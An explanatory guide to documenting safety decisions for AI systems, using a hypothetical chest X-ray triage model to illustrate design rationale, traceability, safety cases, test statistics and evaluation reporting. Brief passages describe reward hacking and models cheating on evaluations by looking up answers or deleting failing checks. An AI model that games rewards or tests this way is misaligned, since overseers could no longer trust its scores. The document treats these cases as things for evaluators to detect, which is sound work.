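*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) reports the most relevant experiment. Fifty master's students in Rome played designers who had inherited a hospital management system. The requirements had changed and the original designers had left. Each student reconsidered two earlier decisions, one with the full rationale, including how important each goal was and how well each option met it, and the other with only the original designers' choice. The students then met in teams of five to agree on a combined set of decisions.

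| | With rationale | Without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant, while the differences in time were not. The team result is striking but rests on only nine teams, after the researchers excluded a tenth for rounding its times. The percentages correspond to six of the nine teams with the rationale and one of the nine without it.

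A bigger problem is that the researchers counted the most popular answer as correct. They noted that it always matched the option they judged most useful. But students who had read the same scores for the same options would tend to agree, which could raise the share of answers counted as correct even if the scores were poor. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a rationale leads successors towards the answer its scores favour, and weaker evidence that this answer is the best one.

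Falessi and colleagues were following up an earlier experiment by Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell, in which 17 people from industry and universities worked out how to make realistic changes to two complex embedded systems. For one system, those who had a document explaining the design were significantly faster and more often correct. The results for the other system were inconclusive.

Readers of a design record need a description of how the system works as well as the reasons for its design. Sutcliffe and Ryan cite a study by Karsenty in which designers reused an earlier mechanical design and could consult its rationale documents. The designers found answers to 41% of their questions in the documents. Many of the other questions were about what the parts did and how they fitted together.

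Writing down the reasons for a decision need not take long. In a training session for the Rome experiment, participants took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch and three minutes to update it after a change in requirements. At that rate, a hundred new entries would take about 28 hours, not counting the time to gather evidence. Teams may be able to reduce this effort by recording less. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with 75 master's students, in which the value of an item, such as an assumption or a related requirement, depended on the reader's task. If a team kept only the items that readers needed at least half the time, it could cut the record by about half. However, an accident investigator may need an item that other readers rarely use, so teams should be careful about shortening records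 of decisions that affect safety.

None of these experiments involved a trained model, and most of the participants were students. But the Rome scenario resembles a common situation in AI development, where a new team inherits a model after the requirements have changed and the original designers have left. Recorded reasons would probably help there too. The benefit could be larger, because a trained model's code reveals less about why it behaves as it does, or smaller, because AI teams often choose a setting because it worked best in a trial and have no deeper reason to pass on. The experiments also measured the quality of design decisions, not harm to anyone. *Design rationale* (2008) notes that after more than 30 years of work in the field, many if not most rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

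### Decisions made during training

Some of the most important decisions about a trained model leave only a number in a settings file, or no visible trace at all. For example, an engineer may delete 1,200 blurred X-rays because they look like poor training material. If very sick patients move more during the scan, many of the deleted images will show the patients the system most needs to recognise. The entry for this decision should give the filtering rule, the number of images it removed, and what the engineer found in a sample of them.

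In reinforcement learning, developers choose how to reward a model's outputs with a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer confident ones, training may make the chatbot sound confident even when it is wrong. A useful entry includes the behaviour the team wanted to encourage, the earlier versions of the reward that the team dropped, and any ways the model scored well without doing what the team wanted. The X-ray model's developers make a similar choice when they decide how heavily training should penalise a miss compared with a false alarm.

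The team might also stop training because the results have levelled off, because the model has started to miss more collapsed lungs, or because the computing budget has run out. The saved model could be the same in all three cases, but the reason affects what whoever takes over the work should do next. More training might well improve the model if the budget ran out, but would probably harm it if it had already begun to get worse.

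Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and later choose one to release. Suppose the X-ray team compares twenty checkpoints, each with a true miss rate of 2.2%. On 2,000 collapsed lungs, each should miss about 44, but chance will typically move the count up or down by about seven. The best of the twenty could easily miss fewer than 40 and appear to meet the 2% limit. Readers can't detect this from the chosen checkpoint's score alone, so the team should also record how many checkpoints it compared, on which images, and by which measure. NIST similarly advises developers to document their criteria for choosing metrics and the metrics they considered but did not use.

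Teams often make these choices in the middle of other work, so a running logbook suits them better than a formal entry for every choice. In 2022 Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, a large language model that is now mainly of historical interest. In dated notes, the engineers monitoring the training run recorded what broke, what they tried and how they restarted. In the accompanying paper, Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) shot up, the engineers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

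A similar note for the X-ray model might read: "02:40. Misses rising since step 18,000. Restarted from 16,000 at half the learning rate. Did not try larger batches, no machines free." It takes a minute to write and records an option the engineer did not try and why.

But logbooks are hard to search. Parnas and Clements criticise "stream of consciousness" documentation, in which writers record facts as they think of them and readers can't find what they need later. Teams can avoid this problem by writing a full decision entry for any logged choice that turns out to affect a hazard, and linking it to the original note.

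### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People often decide first and find good-sounding reasons later. The X-ray engineer might choose 0.3 because an earlier product used it, then write a paragraph about balancing misses against false alarms. Fischer and colleagues accept that designers have to reconstruct some of their reasons afterwards, and Parnas and Clements recommend presenting a tidier process than the one that was followed. A sceptic could conclude that decision records are mostly made up.

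How much this matters depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to change the cut-off needs to know whether 0.3 is a good choice, and can check the miss rates whatever the original motive was. Even reasons written down later can help such a reader. In the experiment by Bratthall and colleagues, a retrospective design document still improved people's work on one of the two systems.

An accident investigator needs to know how a team reached its decision, because a company that tested four cut-offs and a company that copied one from an old product have different faults to correct. Parnas and Clements, however, compare design documents to published proofs, whose readers care about the theorem and not about how the mathematician found it. They also recommend rewriting the documents after each change as if the new design had been the original one, which keeps a manual readable but erases the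 history the investigator needs. A team can keep both the readable manual and the history by freely rewriting its description of the current system while leaving old decision entries as they are and adding new ones.

Teams can also make it harder to invent reasons by agreeing on the criteria before they see the results and recording a prediction that might prove wrong, such as "radiologists will open flagged images within 30 minutes". Fischer and colleagues point out that designers can later compare such predictions with what happens in use. Reviewers should also not punish people for recording unflattering reasons. Parnas and Clements list economic pressure to reuse old software among the ordinary causes of design choices, and "we already had the code and the deadline was Friday" is a usable entry because the next team can learn from it that nobody has yet compared the alternatives. A long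 record with no reasons of that kind is probably incomplete.

These record-keeping habits do not reveal anyone's true motives, and an entry written after the outcome is known deserves less trust than one written before. But these problems are worse for a team that writes nothing, because after an accident its members will have to explain their decisions from memory, when they have the strongest incentive to look careful.

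## Linking each hazard to a safeguard and its evidence

A decision entry explains one choice. To learn whether that choice made patients safer, a reader has to connect it to a hazard and a test result, which are often in separate documents written by different people. Traceability means having links that let a reader go from a hazard to its safeguard, test and result, and back again. According to Rahimi and Cleland-Huang in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), certification guidelines in safety-critical fields prescribe such links so that developers can show they have dealt with every hazard.

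### The chain for one hazard

A complete chain has six parts:

1. Hazard: the state of the system that can lead to harm.
2. Safety requirement: what must happen, or never happen, to control the hazard.
3. Design measure: the feature or working practice that meets the requirement.
4. Test: a procedure for checking the measure, with a pass mark.
5. Result: what happened in the test, and on which version.
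6. Accepted remaining risk: what could still go wrong, and who agreed to live with it.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) advise engineers to write requirements mainly as changes the system should bring about in the world, and to specify the mechanism later. They also warn that safeguards create hazards of their own. Once designers add a fire suppression system, for example, they have to consider what happens if it fails.

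The X-ray team trained its model only on images from the radiology department's fixed machines. Hospitals also use portable machines at the bedside for patients who are too ill to move, and the model may score those images badly. The team's chain for this hazard might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H7 | An X-ray that shows a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue because the model has never seen images from that type of machine and scores it too low. | – |
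| Requirement R12 | An image from an unlisted type of machine must never wait in the ordinary queue. | H7 |
| Design measure D9 | The software reads the machine type from the image file. If the type is not on the approved list, the image goes to the front, marked "not scored". | R12 |
| Test T31 | Send 200 images from three unlisted types through the software. All 200 must go to the front. | D9 |
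| Result | *None on file* | – |
| Remaining risk | An image file may give the wrong machine type. Clara Weiss accepted this risk on 2 April 2026. | T31 |

The team may have run T31 and lost the report, or it may have run out of time. Either way, Weiss accepted the remaining risk based on a test with no known outcome. Someone who saw only her sign-off would have no reason to suspect this.

### Broken links

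Forward tracing follows links from a hazard towards the evidence. Backward tracing starts from a result, a test or a feature and looks for the hazard that explains why it exists. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) describes the belief that teams must store every link twice as a common misunderstanding. A team can store each link once if its tools can work out one direction from the other.

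Forward tracing reveals hazards with no test. The safeguard may work perfectly well, but nobody has evidence that it does.

Tracing tests back to requirements reveals tests that serve no requirement. Some exist because a tester thought of a danger that the hazard analysis missed, and the team should add that danger to the analysis. Others are left over from abandoned features, and counting them among the passes makes the system look better tested than it is.

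Features can lack a requirement too. Engineers call it "gold plating" when someone adds a feature that should not be part of the product, and *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability* warns that testers may not know about the addition and so may never test it. Other extras come with bought or borrowed code. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer who installs a whole software library to get a few trigonometric functions. They want developers to show that any such extra code has no unacceptable effect.

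A result from an older version is harder to notice than a missing one, because it leaves no gap in the table. Suppose version 1.2 of the software passed T31, but the hospital now runs version 1.4, in which a programmer has rewritten the code that reads image files. The result is still good evidence about version 1.2, but to use it for version 1.4, someone would have to explain why the rewrite could not have changed the outcome. That seems impossible without running the test again.

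Links can also be missing at the start of the chain. *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, which drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners, found that most problems blamed on poor traceability arose because people could not trace a requirement back to its origins. For the X-ray system, linking the 2% limit to its decision entry would prevent this.

Keeping links up to date is tedious, and Rahimi and Cleland-Huang note that they can decay badly as a system changes. Large companies struggle with this. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a project with a company in which researchers planned to compare documents from different phases of development, but had to give up because the documents weren't linked. The paper advises companies to be selective about which links they maintain, and stresses the ones between requirements and tests. For the X-ray team, it makes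 sense to keep complete chains for hazards and spend less effort on links for details such as the menu's colour.

### The safety case

Links show which test belongs to which hazard, but not whether the test is good enough or whether the listed hazards cover everything important. Engineers argue those points in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The broader term "assurance case" also covers properties such as security. Sub-claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the lowest sub-claims.

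Many safety engineers draw these arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements:

| Element | Symbol | Example from the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Urgent images from unlisted machines do not wait in the ordinary queue. |
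| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the hazard analysis. |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report of test T31 |
| Context | Rounded box | Version 1.4, adult patients, a radiologist reads every image. |
| Assumption (a statement left unsupported on purpose) | Oval marked A | Radiologists can promptly read up to 50 images a day at the front of the queue. |
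| Justification (a reason for a claim or strategy) | Oval marked J | The team argues hazard by hazard because each hazard has a different safeguard. |

Solid arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows run to its context. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet developed the argument for it. The X-ray team could put one under the claim about unlisted machines until someone finds or produces the result of T31.

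The main claim would be that the software is acceptably safe for ordering adult chest X-rays at this hospital. Sub-claims under it would address the hazards. One would be that the software misses at most 2% of collapsed lungs on images from approved machines.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that putting an argument in a GSN diagram does not make it true. The notation does make it easier for readers to find the step they disagree with. Reviewers of less orderly safety cases often have to do what the group calls "industrial archaeology" before they can identify the argument.

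### How a complete table can mislead

Suppose the team finally runs T31 and all 200 images go to the front of the queue, so every cell in the table is now full. The hospital then buys portable machines that produce 30 images a day, and the software sends all of them to the front, as D9 requires. The cut-off score already sends 44 images a day there, which brings the total to 74, but the team assumed radiologists could promptly read only 50. A patient with a collapsed lung may therefore wait too long even if their image is at the front of the queue.

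Everything in the table is true. The safeguard meets its requirement and has passed its test, but it has also undermined an assumption behind the cut-off score, so the main claim no longer has enough support. This is easy to miss in a hazard table, which deals with one hazard at a time. In a safety case, the assumption about 50 images applies to the whole argument beneath the main claim, so a reviewer can ask whether both safeguards are compatible with it.

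The working group suggests several other ways to test an argument. One is to check whether it covers every hazard, since a hazard nobody thought of won't appear in the table at all. Another is to check whether pieces of evidence depend on each other. If two tests use the same X-rays and a doctor labelled some of them wrongly, the second test adds less confidence than it seems to. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful, as in the group's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays". Reviewers should also check the margin by which a system passes. If the limit is 2%, a miss rate of 1.3% is more reassuring than 1.9%, provided the tests were equally demanding.

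### AMLAS: a safety case for a trained model

General guidance on safety cases offers little help with training data or the choice of a model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. The authors, who work at the University of York, divide the job into six stages and specify the documents for each:

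| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the machine-learning component; the safety requirements that fall to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements in terms the model can meet, such as error rates; results of checking that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Data requirements; a report justifying them; a data generation log; results of checking the data |
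| 4. Learning | Model development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; a verification log |
| 6. Deployment | Log of expected erroneous behaviour; operational scenarios; integration test results |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a worked safety case for a car's automatic emergency brake that detects pedestrians. It counts 34 items of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. The table contains 18 of them. The other 16 are three datasets, the model itself, six blank argument patterns, and six completed arguments that together form the component's safety case.

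In the model development log, developers document and justify every key decision during learning, such as the type of model, its settings and the software tools, and explain how each affects performance or robustness. In one sample entry, developers explain that they chose a threshold to keep false positives below a certain number. The log resembles the logbooks and decision entries described earlier, but AMLAS also uses it as evidence for the safety case. For instance, the safety case includes the claim that the type of model suits the safety requirements, and that claim lacks the support it needs if the developers never recorded why they chose a neural network.

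Work at the data stage would probably have revealed the portable-machine problem. One of the guide's example requirements is that the X-ray images represent machines of types A, B and C in use in UK hospitals. To write a similar requirement, the X-ray team would have to ask the hospital which machines it uses, and could learn about the portable ones before training began.

Hawkins and colleagues want the model verified by people sufficiently independent of the developers, using data the developers have never seen. If developers can see the difficult images, they may fix the model's answers on those images without fixing the general weakness. The verification log therefore has to describe how the team kept the data from the developers.

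Teams that use AMLAS should state its limits in their safety cases. It covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the component's safety requirements are already correct. If the X-ray team should have set a limit on waiting time as well as on misses, a perfect AMLAS file might not reveal the omission. The guide also focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release, so it fits an X-ray classifier much better than a chatbot. Its first version came out before the process had been validated in case studies. Teams have since applied it in healthcare, cars and aviation. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the guide.

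### Recording the doubts

The GSN standard distinguishes two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt a safety argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as an incident report showing that an urgent image from an unlisted machine sat in the ordinary queue. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is correct. For example, a car's speed of 80 mph suggests that its driver is speeding, but not if the car is on a private road.

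Gohar and colleagues, whose criteria for documenting defeaters came up earlier, turned them into a one-page form called a defeater card. It starts with an identifier, type, version, date and status, followed by six questions. For the X-ray system, a card might read:

- What: This card challenges the claim that the model scores images only from machines like those in its training data. A manufacturer's update could change the images from an approved machine while its type stays the same.
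- Why: D9 checks only the machine type. The model could miss collapsed lungs on every image from that machine.
- Who: A radiographer with experience of such updates.
- When: After any update to a machine's software.
- Where: The check against the approved list.
- How: The hospital warns the team about updates, and the team tests the model on new images. The hospital might forget.

T31 could never have exposed this problem, because it used only unlisted machines.

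Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for a drone and for a molecular program that computes with DNA. They published 12 more cards covering seven safety-critical systems. The drone's card describes how conflicting sensor readings about nearby aircraft can make the drone switch between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, and the drone reacted too slowly in two of eight test flights.

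Those numbers describe the drone, and there are no comparable figures for the cards. Without user studies, nobody knows whether teams with cards find more defeaters, or fix them sooner, than teams that keep a plain list. The drone example also has a traceability problem. The paper's text links the doubt to claim G1.2, while the card words the doubt slightly differently and links it to claim C3.2. This small slip shows that a form with a box for the affected claim doesn't guarantee a correct link.

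The cards prompt people to be specific. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. They also admit that a team could fill a file with trivial doubts and leave out the serious ones, a practice they call "defeater hacking".

### Requirements that nobody can complete

The chain from hazard to result works best when engineers can write down exactly what a component must do, which they usually can't for a trained model. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training examples take the place of a written specification. This specification is always incomplete because no team can collect every possible input. The model may also learn something nobody intended. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs treated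 snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can state as requirements. They add that developers find vague requirements appealing in machine learning because the data seem to fill in the details. Relying on data in this way works poorly for rare events, which barely appear in the data and often matter most for safety.

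The usual reply is to specify the data more carefully. The National Academies suggest dividing the system's operating conditions into scenarios and stating for each one how much data the model needs and how the examples should vary. The X-ray team could list scenarios such as a patient lying down, a patient with a pacemaker, or a very small lung collapse, and set a limit on missed collapses for each. A separate verification team would draw up its own data requirements, and a large disagreement between the teams would suggest that one of them had overlooked something.

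Engineers can also add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike anything in the training data. However, the National Academies warn that such detectors are never perfect, and that nobody can check before release whether the unusual inputs used to test them resemble those the system will encounter later. A safety case should therefore list this resemblance as an assumption and say how the team will monitor it. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to monitor key assumptions throughout operation and to have a plan for when one fails.

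### Behaviour that no single part explains

Traceability also assumes that an engineer can point to the part of a system that meets a requirement. In the X-ray software, D9 is a few lines of ordinary code, but the trained model has no such part. A link from the 2% requirement to "the model" is therefore correct but gives the reader very little information. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, concedes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that tracing AI components to top-level requirements "may not be straightforward".

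Other hazards, like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, come from interactions between parts that each work as required. The crowded front of the X-ray queue is a smaller example. Partly for this reason, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes its safety argument about the whole system.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler safeguards. The IET similarly expects many systems to need a protective layer of fixed rules. For the X-ray system, this could be a timer that alerts a radiologist whenever any image has waited an hour. Programmers can trace and test the timer like any other code, and it works even if nobody understands why the model missed a collapsed lung. The alert would come too late for a patient who cannot wait an hour, so the model's miss rate would still matter.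 Some safeguards also need AI themselves, such as a system that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, which has to be able to detect them.

### When retraining breaks the links

Retraining can make many results out of date at once. In a discussion of robots and similar machines, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a claim about a system in use can become invalid without any obvious failure. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, but a change to core behaviour may mean evaluating the system again.

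Suppose the X-ray team retrains its model on 5,000 new images from the same fixed machines. The hazard, requirement and design measure for unlisted machines stay the same. The result of T31 also still holds if the code that reads image files hasn't changed, because the test didn't use the model's scores. But the team must measure the miss rate again and reconsider the cut-off, since a score of 0.3 from the new model may not mean what it meant before. Good links let the team sort the old results this way in an afternoon, instead of having to repeat every test or guess which ones to skip.

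According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update may need only local checks if the component keeps its "interface contract", which specifies what it receives from the rest of the system and what it provides in return. That is reasonable only if the contract covers the meaning of the outputs as well as their format. The retrained X-ray model still returns a number between 0 and 1, so the rest of the software will accept it even if the model now gives most small lung collapses a score of 0.2.

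A team could also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such comparisons in its pattern for systems that keep changing, along with dated evidence that links automatically to earlier versions. Comparisons are useful but can miss a slow decline. If the X-ray team accepted an increase of 0.1 percentage points at each update, the miss rate could climb from 1.3% to the 2% limit in seven updates without failing any comparison. The team should also test each version against the original limit.

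Software can do much of the repeated work. The IET recommends automated tests that check a changed model against the original pass criteria. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each claim with how much effort it takes to renew its evidence, so that software can redo the low-effort checks while people review the complex or high-stakes claims. Researchers have also built tools that find the parts of a safety case affected by a change. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one such tool for machine-learning components, which depends on existing trace links, and another that needs people to filter out false alarms.

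These tools help a team decide what to check, but there is little evidence that they could replace its judgement. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, found little direct evidence for automatic recertification of continuously updated systems. It also warns that a successful update does not prove that the system is still safe. For example, an X-ray model could become more accurate on average after retraining but miss more small lung collapses. So the sensible default is to treat every result that depends on the model's scores as out of date until someone reruns the test.

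## Recording tests and reliability figures

When a team reruns a test after retraining a model, it adds a new figure to the record. A reader can't check a figure such as "1.1% of collapsed lungs missed" without knowing which version the team tested, whose X-rays it used, what it counted as a miss, how many images there were, how far chance could have shifted the result, which images the team left out, and when it set the pass mark.

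The X-ray team chose its cut-off of 0.3 by comparing results on 2,000 images of collapsed lungs. The cut-off may have done well on them partly by luck, so the team runs a final test on new images, and the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 1.4, with its model file and a cut-off of 0.3 |
| Population | 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, one per adult patient, drawn at random from the hospital's archive for 2024 and 2025. Fixed machines only. |
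| Failure | The image stays in the ordinary queue for any reason, including a software crash. |
| Result | 11 misses in 1,000 (1.1%) |
| Uncertainty | The true miss rate could be as high as 1.8% (95% confidence). |
| Exclusions | 14 further images with damaged files |
| Pass mark | At most 12 misses. Clara Weiss set it on 1 April 2026, before anyone ran the model on these images. |
| Other runs | One earlier run on the same images stopped after 300 because a disk filled up. It had 3 misses. |

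The 14 damaged files that the team excluded could have put the model over the 2% limit. If it had missed all of them, the total would be 25 misses in 1,014 images, or 2.5%. This worst case is unlikely, but a reader can calculate it only because the team counted its exclusions. Damaged files will presumably turn up in the hospital's daily work too, and the software will have to handle them.

The definition of failure can hide misses in the same way. If the team counted only low scores as failures, the figures would leave out an image that crashed the software, even though the patient would still be waiting for a result.

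The version entry should cover the test software as well as the system, because fixing a bug in the test can change a score even if the model hasn't changed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends recording the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of a program.

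### How many cases a claim needs

The simplest test to calculate is one that allows no misses. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 2%. The model then has a 0.98 chance of catching any one collapsed lung, and a chance of 0.98ⁿ of catching n in a row. The team wants a system this bad to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, so it needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3.

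The team must test the system on 149 collapsed lungs without a miss before it can claim a miss rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a system with a true miss rate of 2% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this system meets the limit, which would also depend on how good such systems usually are.

If the team wants to allow one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

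0.98ⁿ + n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 236. To claim a stricter limit of at most 1 miss in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 cases without a miss, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) rounded up. For a test with no misses, the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the limit.

These are counts of collapsed lungs, and most X-rays don't show one. If one X-ray in 100 does, the hospital's 400 images a day include four. Collecting 149 would take a little over five weeks, and collecting 2,995 would take just over two years. Testing on 10,000 X-rays is less thorough than it sounds, because only about 100 would show a collapsed lung, and a perfect score on 100 cases rules out only miss rates above 3%.

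Another drawback of small tests is that good systems often fail them. The X-ray model missed 1.3% of collapsed lungs during development. Consider four tests of the 2% limit, each of which gives a system with a true miss rate of 2% at most a 5% chance of passing. If the model's true miss rate is 1.3%, its chances of passing each test are as follows.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a 1.3% system passes |
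|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 14% |
| 236 | 1 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 76% |

A team that picks the smallest test will probably fail it with a perfectly acceptable system, and will then be tempted to try again.

These numbers are valid only if each image is a separate random draw from the patients the claim covers. Ten X-rays of one patient don't count as ten trials, because a model that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

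### Runs that the team abandoned

Suppose a company has a system whose true miss rate is exactly 2%. It tests five slightly different versions, each on its own new set of images, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the company files only the successful run, a reader sees a pass at 95% confidence and cannot tell that four other versions failed.

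A reader who knows about all five runs can correct for them. Limiting the chance of a false pass to 1% per test would keep the overall chance just under 5%, but each test would then require 228 cases without a miss instead of 149.

The 23% applies only if the five tries are independent. A team that keeps adjusting its system and retesting it on the same images gradually fits the system to those images, which is a different problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests exploring with two to five test items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final result. The size of the final set matters more than these shares, which are only a starting point. If a team has 1,000 cases of collapsed lung and keeps 200 for the final test,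 it can't support the 2% claim if the system misses even one of them.

A team may have good reasons to abandon a run, such as a full disk or a bug in the scoring. The Network's guide recommends labelling each run's logs as debugging, development or final, and recording which settings the team tried and discarded, and why. The label is much more useful if the team applies it before the run starts, because afterwards the team can easily relabel a disappointing final run as debugging. The guide also recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on the experiments and review a draft of the report before they begin work on the model.

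### Why a language model's score needs more explanation

The test score of a general-purpose model depends on how the testers ask the question, which tools they provide, how long they let the model work, and who marks the answers. These choices matter much less for an X-ray classifier, which takes an image and returns a number. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities.

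The answer format alone can change a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test in which models had to troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later required models to pick every correct choice, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than o1.

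A model's test score can also depend on its tools and the number of attempts it gets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools) to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 67% of the time, so either figure could be an accurate score.

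The Network's guide warns that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company runs it, for instance because some companies compress its weights. Models also sometimes score well by cheating, for example by looking up the answers online or deleting the checks that their code fails. Cheating can't be detected from the score alone, so testers have to read the transcripts. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, describes using AI tools to find such cases in its own evaluations. If another model marks the answers, the Network's guide recommends comparing a sample of its marks with human ones.

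In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a tester who makes little effort will tend to find a model safe. Readers can tell how thorough the test was only from a record of the prompts, tools, computing budget and time used.

A reader also needs to know what the margin of error covers. NIST, which tested 22 models on three benchmarks, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Running a model on the same 33 questions a hundred times would measure its accuracy on those questions precisely, but would show little about how it handles other questions of the same kind.

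### Measure 7.3 of the EU Code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns much of this into a commitment. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory's Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe:

- how the signatory ran the evaluations
- which tests and tasks they involved
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model's abilities
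- how the scores compare with human baselines (where these apply), between versions of the model and between test settings

The signatory must also describe the access and other resources its evaluators had. Appendix 3 of the Code sets minimum standards for these. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give the model tools like those it will have in use. They need enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. They also need enough time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. If a Model Report showed that evaluators had only five days, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt a low score.

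Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that affected the company's understanding of a risk. Five samples are enough to show what the questions look like and whether the marking seems sensible, but they will usually miss rare problems. If the model cheated in half of its transcripts, five random ones would include an example 97% of the time. If it cheated in 10%, the chance would fall to 41%, and at 1% it would be 5%. The AI Office may ask for a larger sample, and would need 299 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of transcripts.

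The samples must be random, which should stop a company from choosing flattering ones. The measure does not specify how to draw them, so a careful team would record its method. It also does not mention the number of runs, the margin of error or the date the pass mark was set. But Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible, and an outsider could hardly reproduce a result without knowing the number of runs. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

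### STREAM and the first scores

Model Reports go to the AI Office, while most outsiders have only what companies publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for public reports. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though the authors expect much of it to suit other subjects. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

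STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
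| Performance | Average or top scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreements |

A company earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For full credit on the test scores that would rule a danger in or out, it must state whether it chose them before or after the test. For automated marking, it must name the model used, partly because marking models tend to favour others from the same family. A company may withhold hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

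McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report results under alternative conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking. But none of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a full list of abandoned runs, so a company could score well while omitting some. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the design clearly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

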